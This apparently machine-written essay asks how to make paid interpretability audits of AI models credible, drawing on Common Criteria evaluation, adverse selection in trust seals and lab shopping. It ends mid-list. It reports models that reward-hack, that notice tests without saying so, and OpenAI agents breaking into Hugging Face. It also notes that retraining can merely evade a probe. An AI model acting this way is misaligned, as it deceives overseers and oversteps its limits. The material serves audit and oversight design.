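# Making third-party interpretability audits of AI models credible when the audited company pays

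## Security evaluation and AI model audits: the parties and the terms

Third-party evaluation is the examination of a product by someone who neither makes it nor relies on it. Buyers and governments want it when they cannot judge the product themselves. An agency that buys a firewall can read the data sheet, but it lacks the source code and the months needed to attack the device properly. A hospital that builds on a large language model is in a worse position, because the developer (the company that builds the model) usually keeps the weights secret, and nobody can simply read off what those billions of numbers mean. Both customers therefore rely on a report. In computer security, a commercial laboratory normally writes that report, and the vendor (the company whose product is examined) chooses and pays the laboratory.

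Product certification predates IT security evaluation. Anderson and Fuloria's *Certification and Evaluation* begins with nineteenth-century steam boilers, whose explosions led insurers and others to devise certification procedures, and with Underwriters' Laboratories, which William Merrill founded in 1894 to examine fire doors and extinguishers for the insurance industry. Those examiners worked for insurers, who had to pay for fire damage, whereas an IT security laboratory works for the seller, and the scheme relies on government supervision to offset this conflict of interest.

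Evaluation is the examination of the product, and certification is a body's formal statement of the result. Accreditation is the approval of those who evaluate or certify, and it concerns their general competence rather than their work on a particular product. "Audit", the usual word in AI, covers both the examination and the report on it. People often use it without saying whether anyone certifies the result or has accredited the auditor.

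### A firewall under the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is the main international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, and more than thirty countries recognise its certificates. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, gives a first-hand account of how it works, based on performing evaluations at an accredited commercial laboratory in the United States. In that country, certification decides which products can enter national security systems, so a firewall vendor that wants to sell to that market has little choice about taking part.

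The vendor begins by writing a security target, a document that states which parts of the product the laboratory will evaluate and what the vendor claims about them. For a firewall, the evaluation might cover the packet filter and the remote administration interface but not the company directory that handles logins. The vendor might claim that the firewall refuses outdated versions of an encryption protocol and checks digital certificates in full. The evaluators examine only what the security target lists.

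A vendor that writes its security target from scratch could claim very little. Protection profiles partly address this by listing threats and requirements for a whole class of products, such as firewalls or smartcards, which a vendor can use to write its security target. Profiles differ because each class of product faces different threats. As Anderson and Fuloria point out, a smartcard profile may put less emphasis on keeping data confidential than on making the card hard to tamper with or copy. In the United States, a government body called the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) publishes the profiles, and a security target has to match the relevant profile's requirements one for one.

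The evaluation assurance level, or EAL, grades how thoroughly the laboratory examines a product. It runs from EAL1, where evaluators do little more than check that the functions work as described, to EAL7, which requires a formally verified design. A higher level means more evidence and closer scrutiny of the same claims, not that the firewall has better defences, and a vendor could in principle earn a high level on a modest security target. The American scheme has replaced the levels with exact conformance, under which a security target claims everything the profile requires and nothing more. Certificates elsewhere still carry EALs.

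The firewall then goes to the laboratory. The evaluators follow the vendor's installation guide until the device reaches the evaluated configuration, which is the setup the certificate will cover, and then run the prescribed tests. In Patel's illustration, the security target lists twelve cipher suites (combinations of encryption methods), and the evaluators try them one at a time and find that the device accepts nine. They also present a deliberately broken chain of digital certificates to see whether the firewall refuses it. They analyse the product for vulnerabilities, keep packet captures as evidence for their verdicts, and report the results in an evaluation technical report. The evaluation takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

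The certification body, in most countries a government agency, reviews that report and issues the certificate. It usually works from the laboratory's record and does not repeat the tests. The accreditation body inspects the laboratory's staff, equipment and methods. In the United States, this is the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program, part of the standards agency NIST. The national certification schemes also periodically assess one another, because each has agreed to honour the others' certificates.

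The laboratory checks the vendor's product, the certification body checks the laboratory's work on that product, and the accreditation body checks whether the laboratory is fit to do such work. The buyer has no contract with any of these three bodies and sees only the security target and a certification report, which the scheme publishes, while the technical report stays confidential. The vendor pays the laboratory, an arrangement that dates from the move away from evaluation by government engineers. This makes possible lab shopping, in which a vendor chooses the evaluator it expects to be most lenient, quickest or least curious. A second weakness is paperwork compliance, which occurs when evaluators ask for documents about process, those documents satisfy the standard, and nobody tests the property that matters.

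FIPS 140 is an older and narrower American standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that holds keys and performs encryption. Accredited laboratories test a module against one of four levels, and level 4 has the strictest requirements for resisting physical tampering.

### What an interpretability audit does

Most outside testing of AI models has used black-box access, in which the tester sends inputs and studies outputs. In an interpretability audit, an outside examiner also studies the model's internal workings, which requires white-box access, the ability to inspect them directly. The case for white-box access has strengthened as models have improved, because more of their reasoning now happens without appearing in their written output. Lindsey (2026) gives this reason in *Interpretability team priorities update*, which sets out the plans of Anthropic's interpretability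 team. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The internals in question are mainly activations. A language model splits text into small pieces called tokens, and each layer of the network turns every token into a list of numbers, often thousands of them. These lists are the activations. They carry a great deal of information about what the model is computing, but they look like noise to a human reader.

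Suppose an auditor wants to find out whether a model can tell when it is being tested and behaves better at those times. The auditor must first negotiate access. At a minimum, they need a machine that runs the model and lets them record its activations. With the weights, they can also alter the model and run it again. Access to earlier versions matters too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this point with the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose well before there was a finished model to give outside testers, so tests of the final version could not have caught it.

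The auditor next forms hypotheses about what a hidden behaviour would look like and where it would show, because nobody can search thousands of numbers per token for "anything bad". Odd transcripts, training data and the record of past incidents all help. For the test-awareness case, the auditor might collect conversations that look like staged exams and others that look like ordinary use, then check whether the model's internals differ consistently between them.

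The simplest tool for answering that is a probe. The auditor collects activations from examples with the property and from examples without it, then trains a small classifier to tell them apart. In its simplest form, the classifier multiplies each number in the activation x by a learned weight, adds up the products and a learned offset b, and flags the activation if the total is above zero (w·x + b > 0). Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes classifiers of this general kind, applied to internal signals, for detecting reward hacking, which is getting a high score by cheating on the task. The researchers found a clear internal signal that accompanies the cheating and built detectors that use little enough compute to run in real time. Because someone has to supply the labelled examples, a probe can only detect properties the auditor has already thought to look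 for.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few ingredients from a very large stock:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction that the autoencoder learns in training, and each f is the strength of that ingredient in this particular activation. Researchers call these ingredients features. A penalty during training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero so that people can inspect the features that remain. If only a few dozen out of many thousands are active on a given token, a person can read the passages where each one is strongest and try to name it, for example as "legal language" or "text that resembles an exam". These names are guesses, and two readers may guess differently.

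A more recent method, presented in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), translates activations directly into words by training two copies of a model together. One copy writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried real information. However, the training does not reward descriptions for being true in the ordinary sense, and the team treats them as leads to check. Anthropic used these descriptions when examining Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model had registered a situation as a test without mentioning it in its output, which is the suspicion raised above.

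An audit has to confirm what its interpretability tools suggest. The auditor can remove or amplify a feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) describes one such technique, which removes candidate components one at a time and discards those whose removal leaves the output unchanged. This could discard a component that matters if the network has a spare copy of the same mechanism. The auditor can also test behaviour alone, by rewriting the suspicious conversations so that they no longer look like exams and comparing the results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues corroborated their case studies with other interpretability techniques and with variations of the prompts.

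One way to test an auditor's skill is to use planted-behaviour models, which are deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour. The auditor examines many of these models mixed with sound ones, and is scored on the detection rate, which is the share of faulty models it flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound models it wrongly flags. On a benchmark built around a deliberately misaligned model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents equipped with their tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had produced the fault.

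The report comes last and has to identify the model version, the hypotheses the auditor tested, the evidence for and against each, and what the auditor could not examine. A laboratory evaluating a firewall writes its report against a security target and a published methodology. An interpretability auditor has neither, so the auditor decides, or negotiates with the developer, what question the audit should answer.

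In the best-documented example above, Anthropic examined its own model, Claude Opus 4.6. Developers use the techniques before release, but outsiders still rarely apply them on behalf of people outside the company.

### Who does this work in late 2026

Goodfire, a San Francisco company, is the best-known commercial interpretability firm, and it sells tools. It raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its platform, now sold as Silico, maps a model's internal components during training and monitors them in use. So far, customers have mostly wanted to understand and repair their models. One of the first, the healthcare company Prima Mente, had a model that detected Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. According to SiliconANGLE, Goodfire's researchers discovered that the model relied mainly on the length of the fragments. Such a finding helps a company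 understand its own product, but it falls short of one that outsiders could rely on.

In November 2026 Goodfire also became one of four organisations with staff inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the others as Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Goodfire's task is the closest to an interpretability audit, since its researchers will analyse model internals. But under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication as the work goes on. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. OpenAI had earlier discussed buying Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, and Mowshowitz says Goodfire declined. Anthropic is an investor in Goodfire, so the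 firm best equipped to inspect frontier models has ties to two of the companies that develop them.

METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are evaluators. METR, a nonprofit, studies what frontier models can do and how risky they are. It has employee-like access at Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. At OpenAI, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. The question, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), is whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo also sells a monitoring product called Watcher.

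Transluce, another nonprofit, builds open tools and does research and evaluations. Its six-week pilot with OpenAI concerns the quality of the company's own alignment tests. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and desks. OpenAI also approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for further access. This complicates the comparison with the firewall laboratory, because a developer can hold considerable power over an examiner without paying it a fee. The listed access covers raw written reasoning, transcripts and internal evaluations, but not activations. Much of the evaluators' work at OpenAI is therefore closer to examining the model's records and behaviour than its internals.

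No one on this list sells a finished interpretability audit the way a security laboratory sells an evaluation. Goodfire sells interpretability tools and lends staff. The evaluators examine models, mostly with methods other than interpretability, and also do research.

Two other kinds of organisation influence the field but do not compete in it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, works on audit standards but does not conduct audits. "We're a think tank," Brundage told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. At its launch AVERI had raised $7.5 million of a planned $13 million. Its funders include an insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, and current and former non-executive staff of frontier developers. Government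 institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models by agreement with developers and publish research. They do not sell anything or issue certificates that a buyer could ask to see.

### Who is asking for audits, and who approves the auditors

Demand for outside evaluation exceeds current practice, though little of it has the force of law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a blueprint for complying with the AI Act, tells developers of models with systemic risk to give external evaluators free access for testing, as Kahn reports. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing their models, but it doesn't require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act also relies on published safety protocols and incident reports. Brundage discusses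 the weaknesses of both state laws in a *Scaling Laws* podcast episode on the case for independent auditors (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). Voluntary pledges go further than the statutes. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, 2026, includes a promise of outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web. The strongest proposal comes from Anthropic's CEO. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) includes both testing and auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for American legislation. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), he proposes mandatory tests by government agencies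 or government-licensed third parties, with power to block a release or a training run. Democrats take over Congress in January 2027 and say they want AI legislation, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, expects the administration to veto it.

The comparison with the firewall fails on licensing, because no body appears to offer accreditation for interpretability audits, and no auditor has announced holding one. Accredited firms do certify AI management systems under the standard ISO/IEC 42001, but that certificate covers a company's procedures and does not require examining the inside of a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) calls for an accreditation programme with tiers and specialties, and for an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. It also proposes a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for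 how much confidence an audit gives. The closest thing in use is AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that Transluce will follow in documenting the conditions of its work at OpenAI. AEF-1 covers the terms on which evaluators operate, such as access and independence, but not whether they can find a hidden behaviour. When critics complained in November that the embedded assessors had too little access, OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations yet exist (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

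## What a certificate must do to carry information

A certificate is informative if sound products earn it more often than faulty ones. If both earn it equally often, a buyer learns nothing from it about a product's soundness. These rates depend on every step toward certification, including which companies apply, so a certificate can be uninformative even when the laboratories do careful work.

### Lemons and signals

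The economist George Akerlof illustrated the underlying problem in 1970 with used cars, and Anderson and Fuloria retell his example with numbers. A town has 100 used cars for sale. Fifty are reliable and worth $2,000 each, and the other fifty are lemons that keep breaking down and are worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. A buyer choosing blindly might offer the average, $1,500, but nobody with a reliable car will sell at that price unless they have to. The good cars leave the market, and the price drops towards $1,000 because almost everything left is a lemon. Some buyers would still pay $2,000 for a reliable car, but its owner can't prove that it is one.

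Car dealers respond with "approved used car" schemes, in which they inspect a car and guarantee it. The guarantee probably reassures buyers more than the inspection does, because a dealer who guarantees a lemon has to pay for the repairs. Economists call such a commitment a signal. Anderson and Fuloria say that a certificate works as a signal only if it is cheaper for a good vendor to obtain than for a bad one.

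A flat fee doesn't meet that condition, since it costs both vendors the same. Neither does a demand for documents, which the maker of a bad firewall can write as easily as anyone else. The examination can meet it if the evaluators find the faults, because a vendor with many faults then faces repairs, delays and repeat tests that a vendor with few faults avoids.

### The chance that a certified product is faulty

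Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let f be the share of submitted products that are faulty, m the share of faulty products that pass, and s the share of sound products that pass. Then

P(faulty | pass) = f·m / (f·m + (1 − f)·s)

In the terms used for AI audits, m is one minus the detection rate and s is one minus the false-alarm rate.

Suppose vendors submit 1,000 products, of which 100 are faulty, and 95% of the sound ones, or 855, are certified. If a scheme also certifies one in five faulty products, 20 of the 875 certified products are faulty, or about 2.3%. If a second scheme certifies nine in ten faulty products, 90 of 945 are faulty, or about 9.5%. The risk without a certificate is 10%, so a certificate from the second scheme gives a buyer almost no information. The second scheme still rejects 55 products, which might look rigorous from outside, but 45 of them are sound.

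The formula takes the applicants as given, but companies choose whether to apply. Adverse selection occurs when the companies with the most to hide are the keenest to get the certificate. Suppose that, in the same market of 1,000 products, the vendors of all 100 faulty products apply, but only one in five of the other vendors do, because their customers already trust them. The stricter of the two laboratories above would pass 171 of the 180 sound products submitted and 20 of the 100 faulty ones, so 10.5% of certified products would be faulty, slightly more than the 10% in the market as a whole.

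Compulsory certification removes this particular problem because good and bad vendors alike have to apply. American policy has required it for products in national security systems since July 2002. Mandatory tests of frontier models, as Amodei proposes, would have the same effect. When audits are voluntary, developers choose whether to be audited.

### The TRUSTe privacy seal

*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009; first circulated in 2006) measured adverse selection among real certificates. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites for up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on the sites' own accounts of their practices. To find out which sites deserved trust, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software gave each sign-up form a unique email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also used virtual computers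 to install programs that the sites offered and scan for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

He compared TRUSTe's members with other sites among the most visited on the web. Of the 924 certified sites, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 13,148 (2.5%) of the 528,457 uncertified sites, so seeing the seal should have made a visitor more suspicious.

One serious objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things that TRUSTe's rules did not forbid. A certified site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking any of those rules. Edelman replies that users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. That is a fair answer about what users learned from the seal, but it doesn't show that TRUSTe misapplied its own rules. A second serious objection is that TRUSTe's members tended to run complex sites, which have more ways to fail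 an automated test. When Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the association remained statistically significant, but the coefficient was about half as large, so complexity probably explains some of the gap.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study. It objected that SiteAdvisor sometimes wrongly called sites untrustworthy, and that one of the sites Edelman had singled out was never certified and was on the member list only because of a database error. Removing one site out of fifty would barely change the result.

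Why would bad sites want the seal more? Edelman (2006), in the working draft of *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, models the decision. A site gains from a seal if

visitors × profit per sale × share of naive visitors × their extra chance of buying > cost of the seal

The left-hand side, a site's gain from the certificate, depends on how much people already trust the site, not on whether it is honest. A site such as eBay gains little because people already trust it, while an unknown site may gain a lot. Dishonesty can affect only the cost, and only if the certifier checks.

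Edelman thinks the scheme survived despite its useless seal because users learn slowly, so the good reputation of early members helps later ones. His figures fit that account. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 on the full list in January 2006, although he had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour.

A stricter competitor, BBBOnLine, required sites to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy. This is encouraging, but the count is very small and the difference was not statistically significant. Among complex sites, the estimate had the opposite sign. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

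### When every product passes

In October 2004 Jean Schaffer, the director of NIAP, told a conference that 100% of the products evaluated under the American Common Criteria scheme had been approved, according to Nextgov's *NIAP chief touts Common Criteria* (2004). By the formula above, that approval rate appears to make the certificate uninformative. If every product passes, m and s are both 1, and the chance of a fault after a pass is f, the same as before the evaluation.

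But Schaffer also reported that testing had removed exploitable flaws from 30% of the products, and that about 40% had gained new or extended security features. The formula assumes that vendors don't change their products between submission and certification, but here they often did. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 products were faulty. If evaluators catch 80 of those and the vendors repair them properly, all 1,000 products can pass and 2% of them will be faulty, slightly better than under the strict scheme that refused 125 products. If evaluators catch only 10, the figure is 9%. Every product passes in both cases, so a 100% pass rate doesn't by itself show that a certificate means nothing.

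In *Common Criteria*, a blog post about Schaffer's figures, Shostack explains the perfect record differently. Vendors can retry in private until they pass, and the scheme publishes only the final certification report. Shostack admits that any vendor would want a dry run. Private retries do no harm if the vendor makes a real repair before each one, but without repairs they can make a good test unreliable. If a faulty product has a one-in-five chance of passing each independent attempt, its chance of passing at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

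Edelman's draft contains a more flattering explanation for a scheme that never punishes anyone, which is that bad applicants fear the certifier too much to apply. He rejects this explanation for TRUSTe, which had a small staff and had revoked two certificates in ten years. It doesn't fit NIAP either, if 30% of the products really had exploitable flaws when they arrived for evaluation.

Schaffer's numbers are hard to check. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a review by the US Congress's audit office, found that NIAP had not collected and analysed data on flaws and fixes. Officials blamed nondisclosure agreements between laboratories and vendors. They also told GAO that nearly all evaluated products had software flaws and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. That share of products is much higher than 30%, though it may include products with only flaws that no attacker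 could use. A vendor could also withdraw a flawed feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it.

The evidence of improvement is better for FIPS 140, the standard for cryptographic modules. Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002) reports that 80 of 164 modules submitted had flaws in physical security, random number generation or key management. By 2011 the share with flaws was 61%, according to NIST's *ITL’s Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*, which draws on quarterly statistics from the laboratories and says that vendors corrected these flaws during testing. NIST helps run the programme and has an interest in its success, but the figures still suggest that testing led to some improvement.

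None of these numbers gives the share of flaws that the laboratories missed. If evaluators find exploitable flaws in 30% of products, they may have caught every faulty product, or they may have caught only half of the 60% that were faulty. In the second case, 30% of the certified products still have exploitable flaws.

One way to separate the two is to plant errors. *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, gives an example in which a tester finds 70 of 100 planted errors, along with 70 that nobody planted. This suggests the tester caught about 70% of the errors, so about 30 unplanted ones probably remain. According to the chapter, the true number is almost always higher, because real errors differ from planted ones. Planted-behaviour models apply the same idea to AI auditors.

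A scheme that fails products is not necessarily more informative. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, runs a quick certification for simpler products, in which the laboratory has a fixed number of days. ANSSI's slides, *Activité du centre de certification*, show roughly 105 products certified between 2009 and 2017 and about 80 not certified, some of which may have been withdrawals. Vendors there run a real risk of not being certified, which is a good start. But TRUSTe also said that it turned away 12% of applicants and that every site it certified had first had to change something, and its members were still worse than average.

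### Sorting and improving

A certificate sorts products if faulty ones are less likely to get it. An evaluation improves products if it leaves them with fewer faults. The same examination can do both, but a scheme's defenders often answer critics' questions about sorting with evidence of improvement. Carolyn Hodge did so openly on TRUSTe's behalf in a comment beneath its reply to Edelman, where she wrote that his job was to weed out bad companies and TRUSTe's was to make companies change.

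Customers who rely on an AI audit mainly need it to sort safer models from riskier ones. A hospital that is choosing between two models, or deciding whether one of them may handle patient records unsupervised, wants to know how likely it is that this version still has a dangerous fault. Hearing that the audit led to eleven fixes doesn't help the hospital much unless somebody can estimate how many faults the auditor missed. Improving the model is valuable to the developer and the public, but it doesn't require a certificate. The developer can get the improvements privately, as Goodfire's customers already do, and the public benefits from a safer model whether or not they ever see a report.

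Sorting may matter less in a market with so few frontier developers, all of whom can afford to repair a model until it passes. But the hospital can still reject a version, wait for the next one or restrict what the model is allowed to do, and a pass helps with those decisions only if the auditor would have withheld it from a faulty model.

Repairs to AI models are also harder to trust. When a vendor patches a firewall that accepted a broken chain of digital certificates, the evaluators can present the broken chain again and confirm that the firewall now rejects it. If a developer retrains a model until a probe stops flagging it, the bad behaviour may be gone, or the retraining may have changed only the internal pattern that the probe had learned to recognise. To find out which, the auditor needs to examine the retrained model with methods the developer did not use to guide the repair.

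## Lab shopping when the audited company chooses and pays

The worked example above assumed a single laboratory, but real schemes have several, and some are stricter than others. Suppose four laboratories each pass 20% of faulty products and a fifth passes 90%. If vendors spread themselves evenly, 34 of the 100 faulty products get through, and about 3.8% of certified products are faulty. If every vendor with a faulty product goes to the lenient laboratory, 90 get through and 9.5% of certified products are faulty, close to the 10% that a buyer would face without certification. The other four laboratories' strictness then has no effect, because they receive no faulty products.

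This can happen whenever vendors prefer the laboratory that asks the fewest questions, even if they do not know that their products are faulty.

### From government engineers to commercial laboratories

Vendors have not always been able to choose their evaluators. In 1970 a US Defense Department task force under Willis Ware recommended that experts "acting for the Responsible Authority" inspect any computer system that handled classified information. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, trace most of the banking industry's certification standards back to that report. The department's 1983 Orange Book put the advice into practice. The only evaluator was the National Computer Security Center, a division of the National Security Agency, whose engineers examined products at public expense. A vendor needed a government sponsor to have a product examined, and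 the examination often took two or three years.

This had drawbacks, which Lipner (2015) describes in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. Lipner reviewed the standard before its release and later led Microsoft's programme for secure software development. By his figures, the centre completed between two and six evaluations a year until 1993, and 76 in the fifteen years to 1998, including some repeat evaluations of the same product. Evaluators and vendors argued about what the standard's terms meant, and the evaluators had the final say. One 1988 entry in a forum they shared defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant". Evaluators also demanded extensive design documents even for the lower classes, where the Orange Book required little, so vendors hired people to write documents that their own developers did not use.

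The strictness was sometimes justified. A draft of the standard had named RACF, IBM's access-control product, as an example of what should reach class C2. The evaluators rated it one class lower, apparently because it let new files contain data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought the fix would slow the product too much, but a competitor included it and received a C2 rating. A laboratory that needed IBM's business might have been more lenient.

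Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good. Much of the harm he describes came from the standard, which pushed vendors towards features that commercial customers never wanted, for separating levels of classified information. Commercial laboratories applying the same standard would have demanded the same features. But the delays and one-sided rulings count against having a single government evaluator.

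European governments had their own criteria, ITSEC, under which government laboratories kept only the highest levels of evaluation, commercial laboratories did the rest, and the vendor paid. *System Evaluation and Assurance* calls vendor payment "a pernicious innovation" but explains that it appealed because it saved public money and promised a more competitive market. When the Cold War ended and defence budgets fell, the countries that drew up the Common Criteria adopted the European model. Output rose, and *Under attack*, a 2007 Route Fifty article, lists 186 products validated under the Common Criteria. Murdoch and his co-authors criticise the result but accept that there were good economic reasons for moving to commercial laboratories.

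### The race to the bottom, premise by premise

The critics argue that standards fall because the vendor picks the evaluator. On their account, a lenient evaluator saves the vendor money, evaluators need repeat business, and buyers can't tell a lenient evaluation from a strict one, so lenient evaluators take business from strict ones.

The vendor picks the evaluator. It can choose one in another member country, because member countries honour one another's certificates, and it can switch evaluators partway through. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told Route Fifty that vendors were "walking down the street to a second evaluator" when the first would not give them what they wanted. He insisted that this was happening, but he named no vendors and gave no numbers.

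Vendors benefit from leniency because every extra question makes an evaluation more expensive and delays sales to government agencies. How much they benefit depends on why they want the certificate. Wesley Higaki, who directed product certification at Symantec, told Route Fifty, "We're just going through the motions." A company with that attitude has no reason to pay for a thorough examination, while one that would have to compensate customers for a failure has more reason to want its faults found.

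There is less evidence that strict laboratories lose business. Murdoch and colleagues report that laboratories with high standards complain of losing customers. Alan Paller, research director at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, said that some foreign laboratories were making a fortune because they were easier than American ones. Both statements fit the argument, but a laboratory that is losing customers would rather blame its high standards than its prices or service. A proper test would compare each laboratory's market share with the number of flaws that others later found in the products it had passed, but none of these critics offers one.

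Buyers have little way to tell whether a laboratory was lenient, because a certificate looks much the same whichever laboratory did the work, and the technical report is confidential. Anderson and Fuloria compare this with A-levels, the British school-leaving exams. Competing companies sell the exams, and schools enter their pupils for the ones they think are easiest. Universities do not favour one company's A-level over another's, because the government regulates all of them. By 2007 even the chief executive of one exam company admitted that declining standards were a problem. In product security, however, the certification body reads the technical report, and much of the defence of these schemes depends on that check.

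Two cases from the late 1990s show lab shopping. The first concerns the digital tachograph, which records a lorry driver's hours and speed. The British and German governments thought the French proposals were insecure. According to *System Evaluation and Assurance*, the French wrote a relaxed protection profile and sent it to a British laboratory. The laboratory, an army software company that knew nothing about smartcards and did not know that its own government opposed the design, took the job. Britain could either accept weaker road safety standards or challenge the evaluation and damage confidence in the Common Criteria. It accepted the standards, and eight years later the new tachographs began to replace the paper ones.

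Most of Iceland's doctors opposed a national medical database because they were worried about privacy. Its promoters, too, hired a British laboratory with little relevant expertise. The laboratory restated the promoters' design and claims in the language of the Common Criteria, and left out flaws that people had already discussed on Icelandic television.

In both cases the client went abroad and found an evaluator that did not know enough to object, or did not try to. This is good evidence of lab shopping but weaker evidence of a race to the bottom, in which laboratories lower their standards over time to compete with one another. Both accounts come from Ross Anderson, who took part in about half a dozen disputes involving the Common Criteria and admits that people only call him in when something has gone wrong.

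### The UK scheme's reply

The officials who ran the British scheme agreed that competition could cause a race to the bottom without outside control, and said that certification bodies exist for this reason. The national accreditation service must approve each British laboratory under ISO 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, and audits it regularly. The service also audits the certification body, which takes a direct part in every evaluation that leads to a certificate. A vendor may choose any laboratory, but the UK's only certification body works across all of them and holds them to the same quality. The directors of different countries' schemes talk regularly, and the schemes assess one another.

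The officials also answered the charge that fear of undermining confidence in the system had kept agencies from ever removing a laboratory's licence. They said the critics had no evidence of this. Certification bodies have several ways to keep a laboratory up to standard, and they remove its licence only as a last resort. If no laboratory has lost its licence, they argued, that could just as well show that the gentler methods work.

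This is a good reply to the simplest version of the argument. If one body reads every report and sends back the weak ones, a lenient laboratory can't offer its customers much, and using it may even take them longer. In the five-laboratory example, the certification body would bring the lenient laboratory's pass rate for faulty products down towards the others'.

It works less well across borders. A certification body can compare the laboratories in its own country, but a vendor who finds them too strict can go to a laboratory in another country, under a different certification body. Occasional assessments and talks between directors are a much weaker check than reading every report. The reply also doesn't account for the tachograph case, where the laboratory and the scheme that licensed it were both British. A certification body that works from the laboratory's record may also not notice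 that a test is missing if nobody thought to run it.

The absence of revoked licences doesn't settle the matter. Both sides accepted it and drew opposite conclusions. Murdoch and his co-authors still knew of no revoked licence in 2012. Their statement doesn't cover suspensions or laboratories that left quietly after a warning, and it is too old to show how the schemes discipline laboratories now. Better evidence would be how many reports the certification body rejected, how many evaluations it made laboratories repeat, and which laboratories were involved. The UK scheme's reply included no such figures.

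Anderson and Fuloria think a serious scheme would occasionally punish a laboratory as an example to the rest. The tachograph affair suggests that officials may hesitate partly because disowning a laboratory casts doubt on every certificate based on its work, and the government that issued those certificates has to deal with the consequences.

### The Gujarat trial of pollution auditors

The best evidence on the effects of changing these incentives comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Under this scheme, the plants in the study chose and paid the private firms that audited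 them.

The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, despite the system's many safeguards. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years and could audit at most fifteen plants a year. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for false reports. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type in the sample, would cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

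The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a random half of them, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned the auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of the work.
- Engineers from technical colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places.
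- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

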